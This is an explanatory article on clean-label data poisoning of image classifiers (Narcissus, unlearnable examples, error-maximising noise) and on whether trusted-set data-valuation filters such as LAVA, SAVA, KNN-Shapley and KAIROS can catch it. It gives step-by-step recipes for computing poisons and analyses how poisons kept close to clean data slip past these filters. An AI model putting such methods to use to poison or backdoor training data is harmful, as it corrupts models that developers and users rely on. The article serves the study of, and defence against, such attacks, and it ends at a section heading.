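# Data poisoning that looks like clean data, and whether filters based on a trusted set can catch it

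## Poisoned data that keep their correct labels, and the idea of a trusted set

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some of the examples, and when someone else trains a model on the resulting data in the usual way, the model learns a fault the attacker chose. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead alters an input to a model already in use. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, notes that a poison's effect stays in the model for as long as anyone uses it.

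Data poisoning attacks have one of three goals. The first is to lower the model's overall accuracy until it is useless. The second, called targeted poisoning, is to cause a single error, such as mistaking one chosen photograph of a cat for a frog, while the model gets everything else right. The third is to plant a backdoor, which is more general. The attacker picks a pattern, called the trigger, and wants the model to give a chosen wrong answer to any input that contains it. The divisions between these categories are partly convention. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, counts backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, while *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts "availability" attacks, which make a model less useful overall, with "integrity" attacks, which plant a specific behaviour.

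The goals also differ in how easily a victim notices them. Testing the model on clean data reveals a general loss of accuracy but not a backdoor, because ordinary test images don't carry the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the attack success rate next to ordinary accuracy. For a backdoor, this rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model makes the attacker's error.

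### Dirty labels and clean labels

Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which learn from pictures labeled with what they show. The simplest way to poison such a dataset is to tamper with the labels. In an example from *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the attacker stamps a black square in the bottom right corner of some training images and changes their labels to "0". A model trained on this dataset classifies any image with the square as a 0 and classifies unmarked images correctly. This is called a dirty-label attack, and its weakness is that a person who compares a poisoned image with its label can see that they don't match. Li and colleagues point out that shrinking the square or making it invisible doesn't hide the mismatch, since the picture still shows something other than a 0.

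In a clean-label attack, the poisoned data keep their correct labels. Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, ran one on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They picked one photograph of a cat from the separate test set and blended it into 50 training photographs of frogs, which kept the label "frog". The aim was to make the trained model classify that particular cat as a frog. A person checking the training set for wrong labels would not object to these, because the photographs still show frogs. A label counts as clean if a person would judge it correct. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) defines the category similarly, as attacks in which the labels remain semantically correct and the attacker targets the model's internal representation of the image instead.

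A poisoning attack is much weaker when the images keep their correct labels. If a picture labelled "bird" contains a trigger but shows a ship, only the trigger predicts the label, so the model learns it quickly. If the picture shows a bird, the model can predict the label from the bird and ignore the trigger. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, measured the difference on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images. BadNets, the original stamped-pattern attack, had a success rate of 88% in its dirty-label version and 2.6% with correct labels. They found that stamping an arbitrary trigger on correctly labelled images is ineffective unless the attacker poisons around 70% of the target class. Clean-label attackers who want to alter only a few images therefore have to compute a trigger instead of choosing an arbitrary one.

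### What each side controls

The usual setting is a developer who trains on outside data, whether downloaded, bought or sent in by users. As Li and colleagues describe this setting, the attacker can change only the dataset. The developer chooses the model and the training schedule, and can clean the data first. The attacker often doesn't know what model the developer will train, so they compute the poison on a stand-in, called a surrogate model, and hope it also works on the developer's model.

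Two numbers describe how much the attacker can do. The first is the share of the training data the attacker controls, which can be tiny for a backdoor or a targeted poison. The 25 images in the *Narcissus* experiment are 0.05% of CIFAR-10, and the 50 frogs are 0.1%. Shares this small are also realistic for web-scale datasets. Large image datasets are often lists of links, some of which point to domains that have since expired. *SAGE* cites work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset such as LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, just by buying such domains.

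Lowering accuracy across the board takes far more poisoned data. The main clean-label method uses unlearnable examples, which are training images altered so slightly that they look normal, but a model trained on them performs badly on clean images. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known kind. Altering every training image in CIFAR-10, with noise computed separately for each image, cut accuracy on clean test images from about 95% to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing. When only 80% of the images were altered, accuracy was still 87%. A model trained on just the unaltered 20% got 84%, so the altered images added very little but didn't undo what the model learned from the clean ones. An attacker who supplies only part of the data can therefore make that part nearly useless for training, but must control nearly all of the data to ruin the whole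 model this way.

The other number is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any one example. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. Huang and colleagues use this limit because earlier research treats changes of that size as invisible to people. Zeng and colleagues allow the *Narcissus* trigger a budget of 16/255 in the training images. The budget does not limit the combined effect of the altered images on a model.

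The defender's main asset is a trusted set, also called a validation set or reference set. This is a small collection of examples assumed to be clean and used to judge the rest of the data. Just and colleagues assume 10,000 trusted images in their main experiments and argue that this is cheap, since crowdsourcing costs $12 per thousand images, or $120 in total. Crowdsourced workers judge what an image shows, so it's less clear that their checks would keep out the poisons at issue here. A worker who confirms that a picture shows a frog would also confirm a doctored picture of a frog. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Meta-Sift* that most poisoning defences assume a clean set is available, even though developers increasingly use data sources, such as the internet, that are untrusted as a whole.

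### Filtering and data valuation

A defender with a trusted set can use it to filter the training data by scoring each example and removing those with the worst scores. Data valuation produces the same kind of score for wider purposes, such as deciding which supplier's data to buy and how much to pay. Traditionally, an example's value depended on how much worse a model did without it. Calculating that exactly requires retraining the model many times, and the result changes with the choice of model.

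LAVA, the method introduced by Just and colleagues, avoids retraining. It measures how far the training data lie from the trusted set using a Wasserstein distance (roughly, the smallest average distance the examples in one set would have to move to turn it into the other), then estimates how much each example adds to that distance. Examples that push the training data away from the trusted set get low values. *SAVA* (Kessler, Le and Nguyen, 2025), which adapts the method to larger datasets, likewise treats an example as more valuable the more it resembles clean, curated data.

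This should work on dirty labels. In one of their tests, Just and colleagues stamped a square on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and relabelled them "airplane". A stamped dog labelled "airplane" looks nothing like the trusted airplanes and has a different label from the trusted dogs, so it's far from every trusted image. The lowest-valued fifth of the training set contained at least 80% of the stamped images. An image with a true label and an invisible change has no such mismatch between content and label that a filter could detect.

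### The warning in the LAVA paper

Just and colleagues raised the problem themselves in a list of limitations at the end of the paper. They wrote that their design could be vulnerable to poisons that "directly or indirectly minimize the similarity to clean data", and called for research into robust data valuation. They must have meant poisons that minimise the *difference* from clean data, because a poison with minimal similarity would be far from the trusted set, which is where LAVA searches for bad examples.

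LAVA cites two papers for such poisons: the work on unlearnable examples by Huang and colleagues, and "Pan et al., 2022", which its reference list identifies as *Narcissus*. One version of *Narcissus* lists Yi Zeng first and marks Zeng and Minzhou Pan as equal contributors. *Narcissus* alters a few correctly labelled images of one class so that the trained model assigns almost any image carrying the trigger to that class. Hoang Anh Just, Yi Zeng and Ruoxi Jia co-wrote both *Narcissus* and LAVA, so the warning comes from researchers who helped develop one of the two attacks.

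Still, they offered it as a possibility, and neither attack fits their description very neatly. Huang and colleagues choose noise that makes the model's training error as small as possible. Zeng and colleagues choose a trigger that makes a surrogate model more confident that images of the target class belong to that class. The poisons are close to clean images because the budget caps the change, not because either attack minimises a distance to clean data, so the attacks probably fit the "indirectly" part of the warning.

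*Narcissus* may be harder for LAVA to detect than the doctored frogs. Blending a cat into a frog mixes in features of another class, and Just and colleagues explain that this increases the distance between the doctored frogs and the ordinary ones, which gives LAVA something to detect. Zeng and colleagues describe the *Narcissus* trigger as pointing towards the inside of the target class. If that also holds for the features LAVA uses, a poisoned bird could look *more* typical of birds than an untouched one, but this is a guess that has not been tested.

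### Three meanings of "similar"

Part of the difficulty with the warning is that "similar to clean data" can mean at least three things.

The perturbation budget keeps a poisoned image close in raw input to the clean original it came from, meaning that their pixel values are nearly equal. It does not guarantee that the poisoned image is close to any image in the trusted set, because those are different photographs.

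Two images can also be close in their extracted features. A feature extractor is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers meant to capture its content, so that photographs of two different frogs end up near each other even though hardly any of their pixels agree. LAVA measures distances between features of this kind, using a network trained on the trusted set. Images that are close in pixels can still be far apart in features, because neural networks are sensitive to faint patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective uses of such patterns, starts from the observation that almost any image can be changed invisibly in a way that flips the network's answer. An attacker can exploit this sensitivity to move an image a long way in feature space while changing its pixels only slightly, but the movement may also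 expose the poison to a defender who measures distances there.

Two examples can also be close in quality score, meaning that a filter ranks them near each other. A score is a single number, so very different examples can share it, such as a good photograph of a truck and a good photograph of a frog. A poison only needs a score above the cutoff to get past a filter, and doesn't have to resemble any particular trusted example.

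None of the three measures what the example does to a model during training. An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows why that matters. They added random noise within the 8/255 budget to the CIFAR-10 training images. When they drew fresh noise for every image, the network learned without much trouble. When they drew one pattern per class, so that all frogs shared one pattern and all trucks another, the network learned the noise instead of the content and did badly on clean images (although stopping training early, at around the fifteenth pass through the data, could still prevent this). The size limit on the noise was the same both times, so the damage came from the match between noise and label across thousands of images. Such a pattern is called a shortcut, because it predicts the training labels without the network having to learn what a frog looks like. The shortcut can't usefully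 be found in any single image, which is a problem for a method that scores images one at a time, even if, like LAVA, it computes the scores from the whole dataset.

### When the attacker owns the data

The attacker who uses unlearnable examples may well be someone who has put photographs of themselves online and doesn't want a company to train on them. Huang and colleagues proposed the technique for this purpose, and they call the person who alters the images the "defender". In a case study, they altered the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset that also contained 10,525 others. The trained model recognised clean photographs of the 50 only 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. But models that check whether two photographs show the same person still worked well on the 50, because the other faces were enough to train a good feature extractor.

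Papers use different names for the two sides, though the mathematics is the same regardless of which side is in the right. Zhang and colleagues call the image owner the protector and the operator of the unwanted system the adversary. In *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call whoever adds the perturbations the attacker and write of "data exploiters" who want the data back in usable form, but they acknowledge that unlearnable examples are a promising way to protect data.

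The choice of defence does matter to the owner, though. The owner wanted to keep the photographs out of the training set, and a company that detects the altered photographs and discards them does that. The protection fails if the company instead removes the noise and trains on the photographs, as the method of Yu and colleagues allows.

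## How scores based on a trusted set are computed

LAVA uses a trusted set of labelled images to score every image in a labelled training set. SAVA, KNN-Shapley and KAIROS do the same but calculate the scores differently. None of the four requires the developer to train the final model first, so they need little enough compute to run on a whole dataset. The drawback is that the score depends on where an image lies relative to the trusted images and doesn't account for the image's effect on the developer's model.

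### LAVA step by step

Just and colleagues first train the feature extractor from scratch on the 10,000 trusted images. The network classifies only about 65% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but this seems to matter less than one might expect. Other network designs found wrong labels about as well, and LAVA found bad data much better than the same network used directly as a detector.

The next step is to define a cost for matching any training image with any trusted image:

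cost = distance between the two images' features + c × distance between their labels

Features are vectors, so straight-line distance works for them. Labels such as "frog" and "truck" are just names, so LAVA represents each label by the collection of images that carry it. The distance between the training label "frog" and the trusted label "truck" is the Wasserstein distance between the features of all training images labeled "frog" and those of all trusted images labeled "truck". Labels whose images look alike, such as "cat" and "dog", have a small distance between them. The constant c sets how much the labels count. Just and colleagues got their best results with equal weights. When they multiplied the feature distance by 100, LAVA detected wrong labels no better than random guessing. Putting too much weight on the labels also hurt detection.

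Any two training images labelled "frog" have the same label distance to a given trusted image, so only the feature distance can separate a poisoned one from a clean one. A dog labelled "airplane" isn't close to any trusted image in both features and label. But a doctored frog labelled "frog" has almost no label distance to the trusted frogs, so LAVA can detect it only if the doctoring moved its features.

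LAVA then solves a transport problem. Each of the 50,000 training images holds 1/50,000 of the total mass, and each of the 10,000 trusted images must receive 1/10,000. A transport plan specifies how much mass goes from each training image to each trusted one. Its total cost is the sum of every amount moved times the cost of that match, and the lowest possible total is the Wasserstein distance between the two datasets. Because every trusted image must receive exactly its share, a training image's mass doesn't always go to the nearest trusted image, and its score depends on all the other images. If the training set has too many frogs, for example, some of their mass must go to trusted images of other classes.

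Finding the exact optimal plan takes too long at this scale, so LAVA uses entropy regularisation, which adds a small penalty on plans that concentrate the mass on a few pairs. This smooths the plan and allows the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast iterative method, to find it.

The scores come from the dual of the transport problem, which can be described as setting prices. Suppose a haulage firm charges f_i per unit of mass to collect from training image i and g_j to deliver to trusted image j. It can set any prices as long as f_i + g_j never exceeds the cost of matching i with j. The most the firm can earn equals the cost of the cheapest plan. At the prices that earn the most, f_i is the rate at which the distance between the datasets grows when image i gets more mass. The solver already computes these prices, so the scores take almost no extra computation.

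One correction remains. The total mass has to stay at one, so extra mass for one image must come from the others. LAVA therefore uses a calibrated gradient:

calibrated gradient of image i = f_i − average of f over all the other training images

If this is positive, giving the image more weight would move the training set away from the trusted set, so LAVA assigns the image a low value. The developer sorts the images by value and drops the lowest. The method doesn't specify how many to drop.

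A gradient describes the effect of a small change, but dropping an image changes its mass by 100%. Just and colleagues calculate that the gradient's prediction is exact only while an image's mass changes by around 5% to 25%. In the CIFAR-10 examples they plot, the predicted change in distance still followed the actual change closely beyond that range.

A simple case shows how the score depends on distance. All the trusted images and 95% of the training images are at the point 0, and the other 5% of the training images, the poison, are at a distance d. Matching the training set to the trusted set means moving the poison a distance d and leaving the clean images where they are, so the scores of clean and poisoned images differ by d, apart from a factor very close to one. If the attacker halves the distance, the gap between the scores halves too.

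### From distance to accuracy

The distance between two datasets is only worth measuring if it predicts how well a model will do. Just and colleagues give a theorem to support this:

validation loss ≤ training loss + k × ε × W + 2 × k × V × δ

Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and the validation loss is its average over the distribution that the trusted set represents. W is the Wasserstein distance under the cost above. The constant k limits how fast the loss changes as its inputs change, and ε, the model's Lipschitz constant, limits how fast the model's output changes as its input changes. V is the number of classes. The last term covers inconsistent labels, and δ is roughly the chance that a training image and a trusted image lie close together but have different labels.

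If the model fits its training data well and nearby images usually share a label, the first and last terms on the right are small, so a small W means that the model also does well on trusted data. Across several datasets and models, Just and colleagues found that accuracy fell as W rose. They produced the larger values of W by mislabeling up to 15% of the training images, a defect that the cost function handles well.

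Unlearnable examples are consistent with the theorem, even though a model fits them well and still does badly on clean images. A model that learned to rely on faint noise responds very steeply to small changes in its input, so ε is large and the right-hand side can be large even when W is small. The developer doesn't know ε before training, so they can conclude very little from a small W alone.

LAVA measures W on extracted features, but the developer's model usually takes pixels as input. The theorem applies only if ε limits how fast the model's output changes as those features change. If the extractor discards a pixel pattern that the model learns, two images can have nearly the same features but get very different predictions, and no reasonable ε is large enough.

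The theorem is mostly irrelevant to backdoors and targeted poisons, because a limit on validation loss does not limit the attack success rate.

### SAVA

LAVA's transport step needs a table with a distance for every pair of images. Kessler and colleagues calculate that a square table for 100,000 images takes at least 74 GB of memory, and one for a million images takes 7,450 GB. LAVA ran out of memory on 12 GB graphics cards before it could score all of CIFAR-10.

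SAVA avoids the large table by splitting both datasets into batches, with 1,024 training images per batch by default. It solves a small transport problem for every pair of a training batch and a trusted batch, which gives each training image one calibrated gradient per trusted batch. It then solves one more transport problem that moves whole batches. An image's score is the sum of its gradients, weighted by the resulting plan.

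A plan that moves whole batches can't have a smaller total distance than the best plan for individual images. SAVA's distance is therefore at least as large as LAVA's, so its limit on validation loss is looser. Kessler and colleagues saw little difference between the two methods on datasets small enough to run both. They also ran SAVA on Clothing1M, which has over a million clothing photographs from the web with unreliable labels. A classifier trained on the full dataset reached 67.6% accuracy. Pruning by SAVA's scores raised this to 70.0%, while pruning at random made no difference.

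The SAVA paper also corrects LAVA's theory. The LAVA paper claimed that solving only the smoothed transport problem is enough to recover the exact difference in value between any two images, and so their exact ranking. The SAVA paper identifies two errors in the proof. The proof omits the condition that a plan can't move negative amounts of mass, and it writes the entropy penalty without weighting each pair by the mass moved, though the SAVA paper allows that this second error may be a typo. The corrected formula contains a quantity from the exact problem, which generally isn't available after solving only the smoothed version, so LAVA's scores are best thought of as approximations to the exact ones.

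### KNN-Shapley

KNN-Shapley is older and based on a different idea, the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its members. If training examples join a dataset one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for how much it improves the model when it joins, an example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With N examples, an exact calculation normally means evaluating around 2^N different training sets, which is infeasible for any real dataset.

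Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, found a way round this for one simple kind of model. A K-nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by looking at the K training images closest to it. They define a training set's usefulness for a trusted image as the share of those K neighbours with the right label. The Shapley values then follow from a short calculation that starts with the farthest training image and works inwards:

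value of image i = value of image i+1 + (match_i − match_(i+1)) / K × min(K, i) / i

Here image 1 is the training image closest to the trusted image, and "match" is 1 if a training image has the same label as the trusted image and 0 otherwise. The farthest image's score is its match divided by N or K, whichever is larger. Sorting the images by distance takes most of the computing time, so the time grows only as N log N. A training image's full score is the sum of its scores over all trusted images.

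In an example with K = 1, three training images have the labels "frog", "cat" and "frog", ordered from nearest to farthest from a trusted frog image. The farthest image gets 1/3, the middle one gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The values add up to 1, which is the usefulness of the whole set. The middle image gets a negative value because it is close to the trusted frog image but has a different label.

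The formula also shows why correct labels help hide poisoned images from this score. When two neighbouring images in the order have the same label, the middle term is zero and they get the same value. A poisoned frog ranked among ordinary frogs therefore gets the same value as its neighbours for that trusted image. The value depends on rank, so moving the poisoned image has no effect unless it passes one with a different label.

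Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, later fixed a flaw in the measure of usefulness. The original divides by K even when the training set has fewer than K images, which understates how well these sets do. Their version takes just as long to compute and was better at finding wrong labels on most of the datasets they tried.

### KAIROS

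*KAIROS* (Zhu, Prashant and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Wasserstein distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD uses a kernel, a function that turns the distance between two points into a similarity. With a Gaussian kernel, identical points have a similarity of 1 and distant points have a similarity near 0. The kernel's width determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and *KAIROS* sets it to the median distance between pairs of points. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the trusted set plus the average similarity within the training set, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets.

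An image's effect on this distance has a simple formula that needs no solver:

score = average similarity to the trusted images − average similarity to the other training images

Because of the subtraction, an image can be similar to the trusted set and still get a low score if the training set has too many images like it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a narrow enough kernel, the score is positive where trusted images are clearly denser than training images and negative where the reverse is true. This suggests zero as a natural cutoff, which LAVA lacks. The guarantee can fail with a finite sample.

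The same simple case as before works here. All the trusted points are at 0, the training data are 95% clean points at 0 and 5% poison at d, and the kernel has width 1, so the similarity between a clean point and a poisoned one is s = exp(−d²/2). In a large dataset:

- A clean point has a similarity of 1 to the trusted set and 0.95 + 0.05s to the training set, so its score is 0.05(1 − s).
- A poisoned point has a similarity of s to the trusted set and 0.95s + 0.05 to the training set, so its score is −0.05(1 − s).

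The gap is 0.1(1 − exp(−d²/2)). At d = 3 it is about 0.099, close to the maximum of 0.1. At d = 0.1 it is about 0.0005, roughly 200 times smaller. The transport score's gap shrinks only 30-fold over the same range. The kernel is nearly flat at short distances, so the gap shrinks with the square of d when d is small. This helps an attacker who can keep the poison close.

The gap also depends on p, the poison's share of the data. It equals 2p(1 − exp(−d²/2)), so when p is 0.1%, as it was with the 50 doctored frog images, the gap at d = 3 is only 0.002.

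In this idealised case, even a tiny gap is enough because every clean point has the same score and the poison always ranks last. Real clean images vary, and a real trusted set differs by chance from the clean training data. Suppose an image's similarity to individual trusted images has a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging over 300 trusted images, the number Zhu and colleagues use, leaves a random error of about 0.006. This is more than ten times the gap at d = 0.1, so many clean images would score worse than the poison.

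Similarity between images doesn't take labels into account, so KAIROS has a separate term for them. A classifier trained on the trusted set predicts a probability for each class, and the term measures how far the prediction is from the image's label. If the classifier gives a picture a 90% chance of being a frog and a 10% chance of being a cat, the mismatch is about 0.14 for the label "frog" and 1.27 for the label "cat". The combined score is 0.97 times the similarity score minus 0.03 times the mismatch. (The paper's final formula adds the mismatch, which would reward wrong labels, but the derivation has the right sign.) A poisoned picture of a frog labelled "frog" gets almost no penalty, unless the perturbation also fools this classifier.

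### The dispute over LAVA's ranking

Zhu and colleagues argue that LAVA's scores don't correctly measure how the Wasserstein distance changes when an image gets more weight. The distance is also the best result that any "critic" can achieve, where a critic is a function meant to give high values to one dataset and low values to the other. Giving an image more weight changes the distance through the value the current critic gives that image, and it can also change which critic is best. LAVA counts only the first effect. Zhu and colleagues say that this would be fine if the best critic changed slowly enough, but that for the Wasserstein distance it generally doesn't.

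The KAIROS paper checks this by comparing scores with a true leave-one-out ranking, which is made by removing each point and recalculating the result. LAVA's top 100 contained 60% of the 100 points ranked highest by this test, while KAIROS's top 100 contained 99%. This is a serious gap for anyone who pays suppliers according to such a ranking. In the paper's theory, though, leaving a point out means measuring how the distance between datasets changes, without retraining a model. The 99% therefore shows that KAIROS closely approximates changes in its own distance measure, but it isn't evidence that the points it flags would harm a model.

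They also object that the best critic isn't unique, so LAVA's scores could vary arbitrarily. This seems less worrying in practice. The haulage firm could raise all its collection prices and cut all its delivery prices by the same amount, but LAVA removes this ambiguity by subtracting the average. The exact problem can have other ambiguities, for instance when the plan splits into separate groups of images whose prices can shift independently. But LAVA solves the smoothed problem, where every training image sends some mass to every trusted image, so the groups can't separate. The error from smoothing remains, and Zhu and colleagues report that LAVA's scores disagree with the leave-one-out ranking even for the smoothed distance.

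Later papers build on LAVA. *TimeLAVA* (2026) extends it to time series, using a form of optimal transport that doesn't have to move all the mass exactly, and proves that the dual solution is unique. *CAVA* (2026) handles complementary labels, which name a class that an example does *not* belong to. It keeps LAVA's transport problem but replaces the label distance and the score.

### Results on ordinary defects

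These methods work best on defects that greatly change an image's features. Just and colleagues added strong white noise to a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training images and left the labels unchanged. LAVA found all 12,500 noisy images within the first 15,000 it flagged, so a developer who dropped those 15,000 would lose only 2,500 good images from a set of 50,000. The labels were all correct and couldn't help identify the noisy images, but strong noise changes the features so much that the feature distance was enough.

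Irrelevant images are a harder test. Just and colleagues removed one class from the list of labels and spread its images evenly over the other nine classes, as a careless web search might. When deer were mixed in with the trucks, 94% of the first 500 images that LAVA flagged were deer. When cats were mixed in with the dogs, only about 45% were cats, even though a person could tell most of these cats from dogs at a glance. The 45% is still far better than chance, because a class of 5,000 dogs would have received about 556 cats, or 10% of the total.

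Nobody had tried to hide the mislabeled cats. They were hard to find only because cats and dogs have similar features, and LAVA computes label distances from features, so the distance between their labels is small too. Just and colleagues describe the insensitivity of transport distances to small differences as an advantage, because it lets LAVA ignore the normal variation among clean images. The same insensitivity keeps LAVA from detecting anything that differs from clean images by no more than they differ from each other.

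The evidence is less clear on which method is best at finding ordinary defects. Just and colleagues report that LAVA beat KNN-Shapley and the other methods they tried on noise and wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues tested the same two defects on two image datasets and two text datasets, with a fifth of the examples corrupted. KAIROS came first in six of the eight comparisons and second in the other two. LAVA did reasonably well on noise in some of the datasets but was weaker on wrong labels. On noisy news articles, every method except KAIROS was close to random. Each team found its own method best, but under different conditions. LAVA had 10,000 trusted examples in the main tests by Just and colleagues and 300 in most of the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

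Speed also depends on the use. Just and colleagues needed a little under two hours to score 100,000 larger photographs with LAVA and over four hours with KNN-Shapley. Zhu and colleagues found LAVA, KNN-Shapley and KAIROS about equally fast on a fixed dataset. When the data arrived in 100 small batches, KAIROS was up to 50 times faster than LAVA, because it can update its averages, whereas LAVA has to solve the whole transport problem again.

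## How unlearnable examples are made

All unlearnable examples contain noise that helps a model fit its training labels but is useless on clean images. Methods for computing this noise push images in different directions, which affects how easily a filter that measures distances between features can detect the change.

### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues write their search for error-minimising noise as two minimisations, one inside the other:

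minimise over the model's weights: the average over all images of (the minimum over noise of the loss on image + noise)

Each noise value has to stay between −8/255 and 8/255. The outer minimisation is ordinary training. The inner one finds, for each image, the noise that makes the current model most confident in the correct label. Each depends on the result of the other, so the algorithm alternates between them. On CIFAR-10 it runs as follows:

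1. Train the surrogate model for ten steps on the images with their current noise.
2. For each image, work out which direction of change in every colour value would lower the surrogate's loss, and move each value a tenth of the budget in that direction. Cut back anything that exceeds the budget. Do this 20 times.
3. Return to step 1, unless the surrogate's error on the noisy images is already below 1%.

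The surrogate trains for only a few steps at a time, probably because a fully trained surrogate would already predict the labels from the content of the images, leaving little error for the noise to remove. The whole process takes about 60% as long as training a model normally.

A model learns little from an image with a low loss. The usual loss for a classifier is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and its gradient with respect to the model's score for that label has size 1 − p. This size falls from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the image changes the model 50 times less.

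Low loss on the surrogate is only part of the explanation, because the developer's model starts with random weights and has a high loss on every image. The noise must also be easy to learn. If the new model can fit the labels from the noise within a few passes through the data, its loss falls and its weight updates become small before it has learned much about the content. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *When Priors Backfire*. The weights of a network trained from scratch changed much less in total on images with error-minimising noise than on clean images.

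### One pattern per image or one per class

The algorithm above computes separate noise for each image, which Huang and colleagues call sample-wise noise. They also compute class-wise noise, with one pattern per class. Class-wise noise cut accuracy on clean test images to 16%, compared with 20% for sample-wise noise. Unlike the random class-wise patterns they tried, the computed class-wise noise worked throughout training, so stopping early didn't avoid its effect.

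Class-wise noise is also more practical for protecting images that haven't been taken yet. Huang and colleagues computed it from a fifth of the training images and added it to all of them. They also computed patterns on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, by pairing each CIFAR-10 class with a similar ImageNet class, such as "frog" with "tailed frog". These patterns reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to around 10%.

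Class-wise noise also remains more effective if the developer changes the images during training. Mixup, a common technique that blends random pairs of images and their labels, raised accuracy to 59% on sample-wise noise but only to 18% on class-wise noise. But a pattern shared by thousands of images is easier to discover, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Error-maximising noise

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, do the opposite. They train a network on clean images, freeze it, and change each image in 250 small steps to make the network's loss as *large* as possible. Attackers use the same procedure to fool a finished model at test time, but here the altered images go into the training set with their correct labels. A class-targeted version pushes every image in a class towards the same wrong class, for example every dog towards "cat".

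Huang and colleagues tried sample-wise error-maximising noise computed in 20 steps and found that networks still learned well from it. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps and reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.6% to 6.3%. A re-run in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) got 8.2%. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) attributes the difference between the two groups' results to the number of steps, but Fowl and colleagues also applied random image transformations while computing the noise, which may have contributed.

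These accuracies are below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the model must have learned something systematically wrong. Fowl and colleagues argue that the noise contains real features of another class, in patterns too faint for people to see but which a network can use to recognise that class. If the training images of dogs contain cat features, the model learns to associate those features with the label "dog", and then classifies clean images of cats as dogs.

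They support this with several results:

- The model fitted the altered training images almost perfectly (99.99%) but classified the clean originals of those same images correctly only 6.2% of the time. It had learned from the data, but what it learned didn't apply to clean images.
- With class-targeted noise, the model confused exactly the pairs of classes that the noise had linked.
- When they relabelled each altered image with the class the frozen network now saw in it, so that a dog altered towards "cat" was labelled "cat", accuracy on clean images rose from 6.3% to 75.7%.

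Another possible explanation for the last result is that the frozen network's labels carry information about CIFAR-10 whatever images they are attached to. To check this, Fowl and colleagues used the network to label photographs of house numbers and trained a model on the labeled photographs. That model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was much lower, so the altered images themselves must contain useful features.

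An error-maximising poison is therefore clean-label to a person but mislabelled to a network, which might help a filter like LAVA detect it. LAVA's feature extractor is trained on clean images, as the frozen network was, so it could give an altered dog labelled "dog" features close to those of the trusted cats. The dog would then resemble the wrongly labelled images that LAVA detects well. Error-minimising noise isn't designed to move an image towards another class. However, noise computed on one network doesn't always have the same effect on another, so this is only a prediction.

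Class targeting matters most when there are many classes. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, accuracy was 67% with clean data, 37% with untargeted noise and 1.5% with class-targeted noise. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted noise pushes most images towards the same few classes, so it carries little information about an image's label and the model does not rely on it.

### Simpler ways to compute the noise

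Some methods don't need to train a network at all. Liu and colleagues describe three and re-run them on CIFAR-10:

- **Synthetic noise** consists of random patterns drawn so that patterns for the same class resemble each other and a straight-line boundary can separate the classes. The patterns are then enlarged to the size of the image. Generating them took 2.5 seconds.
- **Autoregressive noise** comes from a rule that computes each value from earlier ones. The rule produces local regularities that convolutional networks, the most common type of image network, pick up easily.
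- **Convolution-based noise** comes from passing all images of a class through the same random filter, which slightly blurs or distorts them in a way specific to that class.

Liu and colleagues also introduce a method that does use a surrogate, but only a linear classifier, which multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results. They train this classifier on the clean images, then compute a pattern for each image with two aims. The classifier should predict the image's label from the pattern alone, and it should find all classes about equally likely once the pattern is subtracted from the image. The first aim makes up 90% of the objective. The altered image is the original minus the pattern, so a model trained on such images learns a negative link between pattern and label, which works just as well as a positive one. Computing the patterns for all of CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds,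 compared with 27 minutes for error-minimising noise and 11 hours for class-targeted error-maximising noise.

The table shows how accurately ResNet-18, a standard image network, classifies clean CIFAR-10 images after training from scratch on altered images. The original results are from 2021 and are mainly of historical interest, since few developers now train image models from scratch on such a small dataset.

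| Noise | Original paper | Run by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 95% | 91.5% |
| Error-minimising | 19.9% per image, 16.4% per class | 24.8% |
| Error-maximising, untargeted | 6.3% | – |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 7.3% | 19.1% |
| Synthetic | – | 23.9% |
| Autoregressive | – | 17.6% |
| Convolution-based, full strength | – | 24.7% |
| Convolution-based, limited to 8/255 | – | 87.5% |
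| Linear classifier | – | 12.9% |

The differences between the two columns are as large as the differences between many of the methods, so a gap of a few percentage points is not a good basis for ranking them. At full strength, convolution-based noise changes colour values by an average of about 22/255, well over the usual budget, and it has almost no effect when held to 8/255. The synthetic and autoregressive methods limit the total size of the change instead of the largest single change. If the change were spread evenly over an image, their limit would allow about 4.6/255 per value.

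### The shortcut explanation

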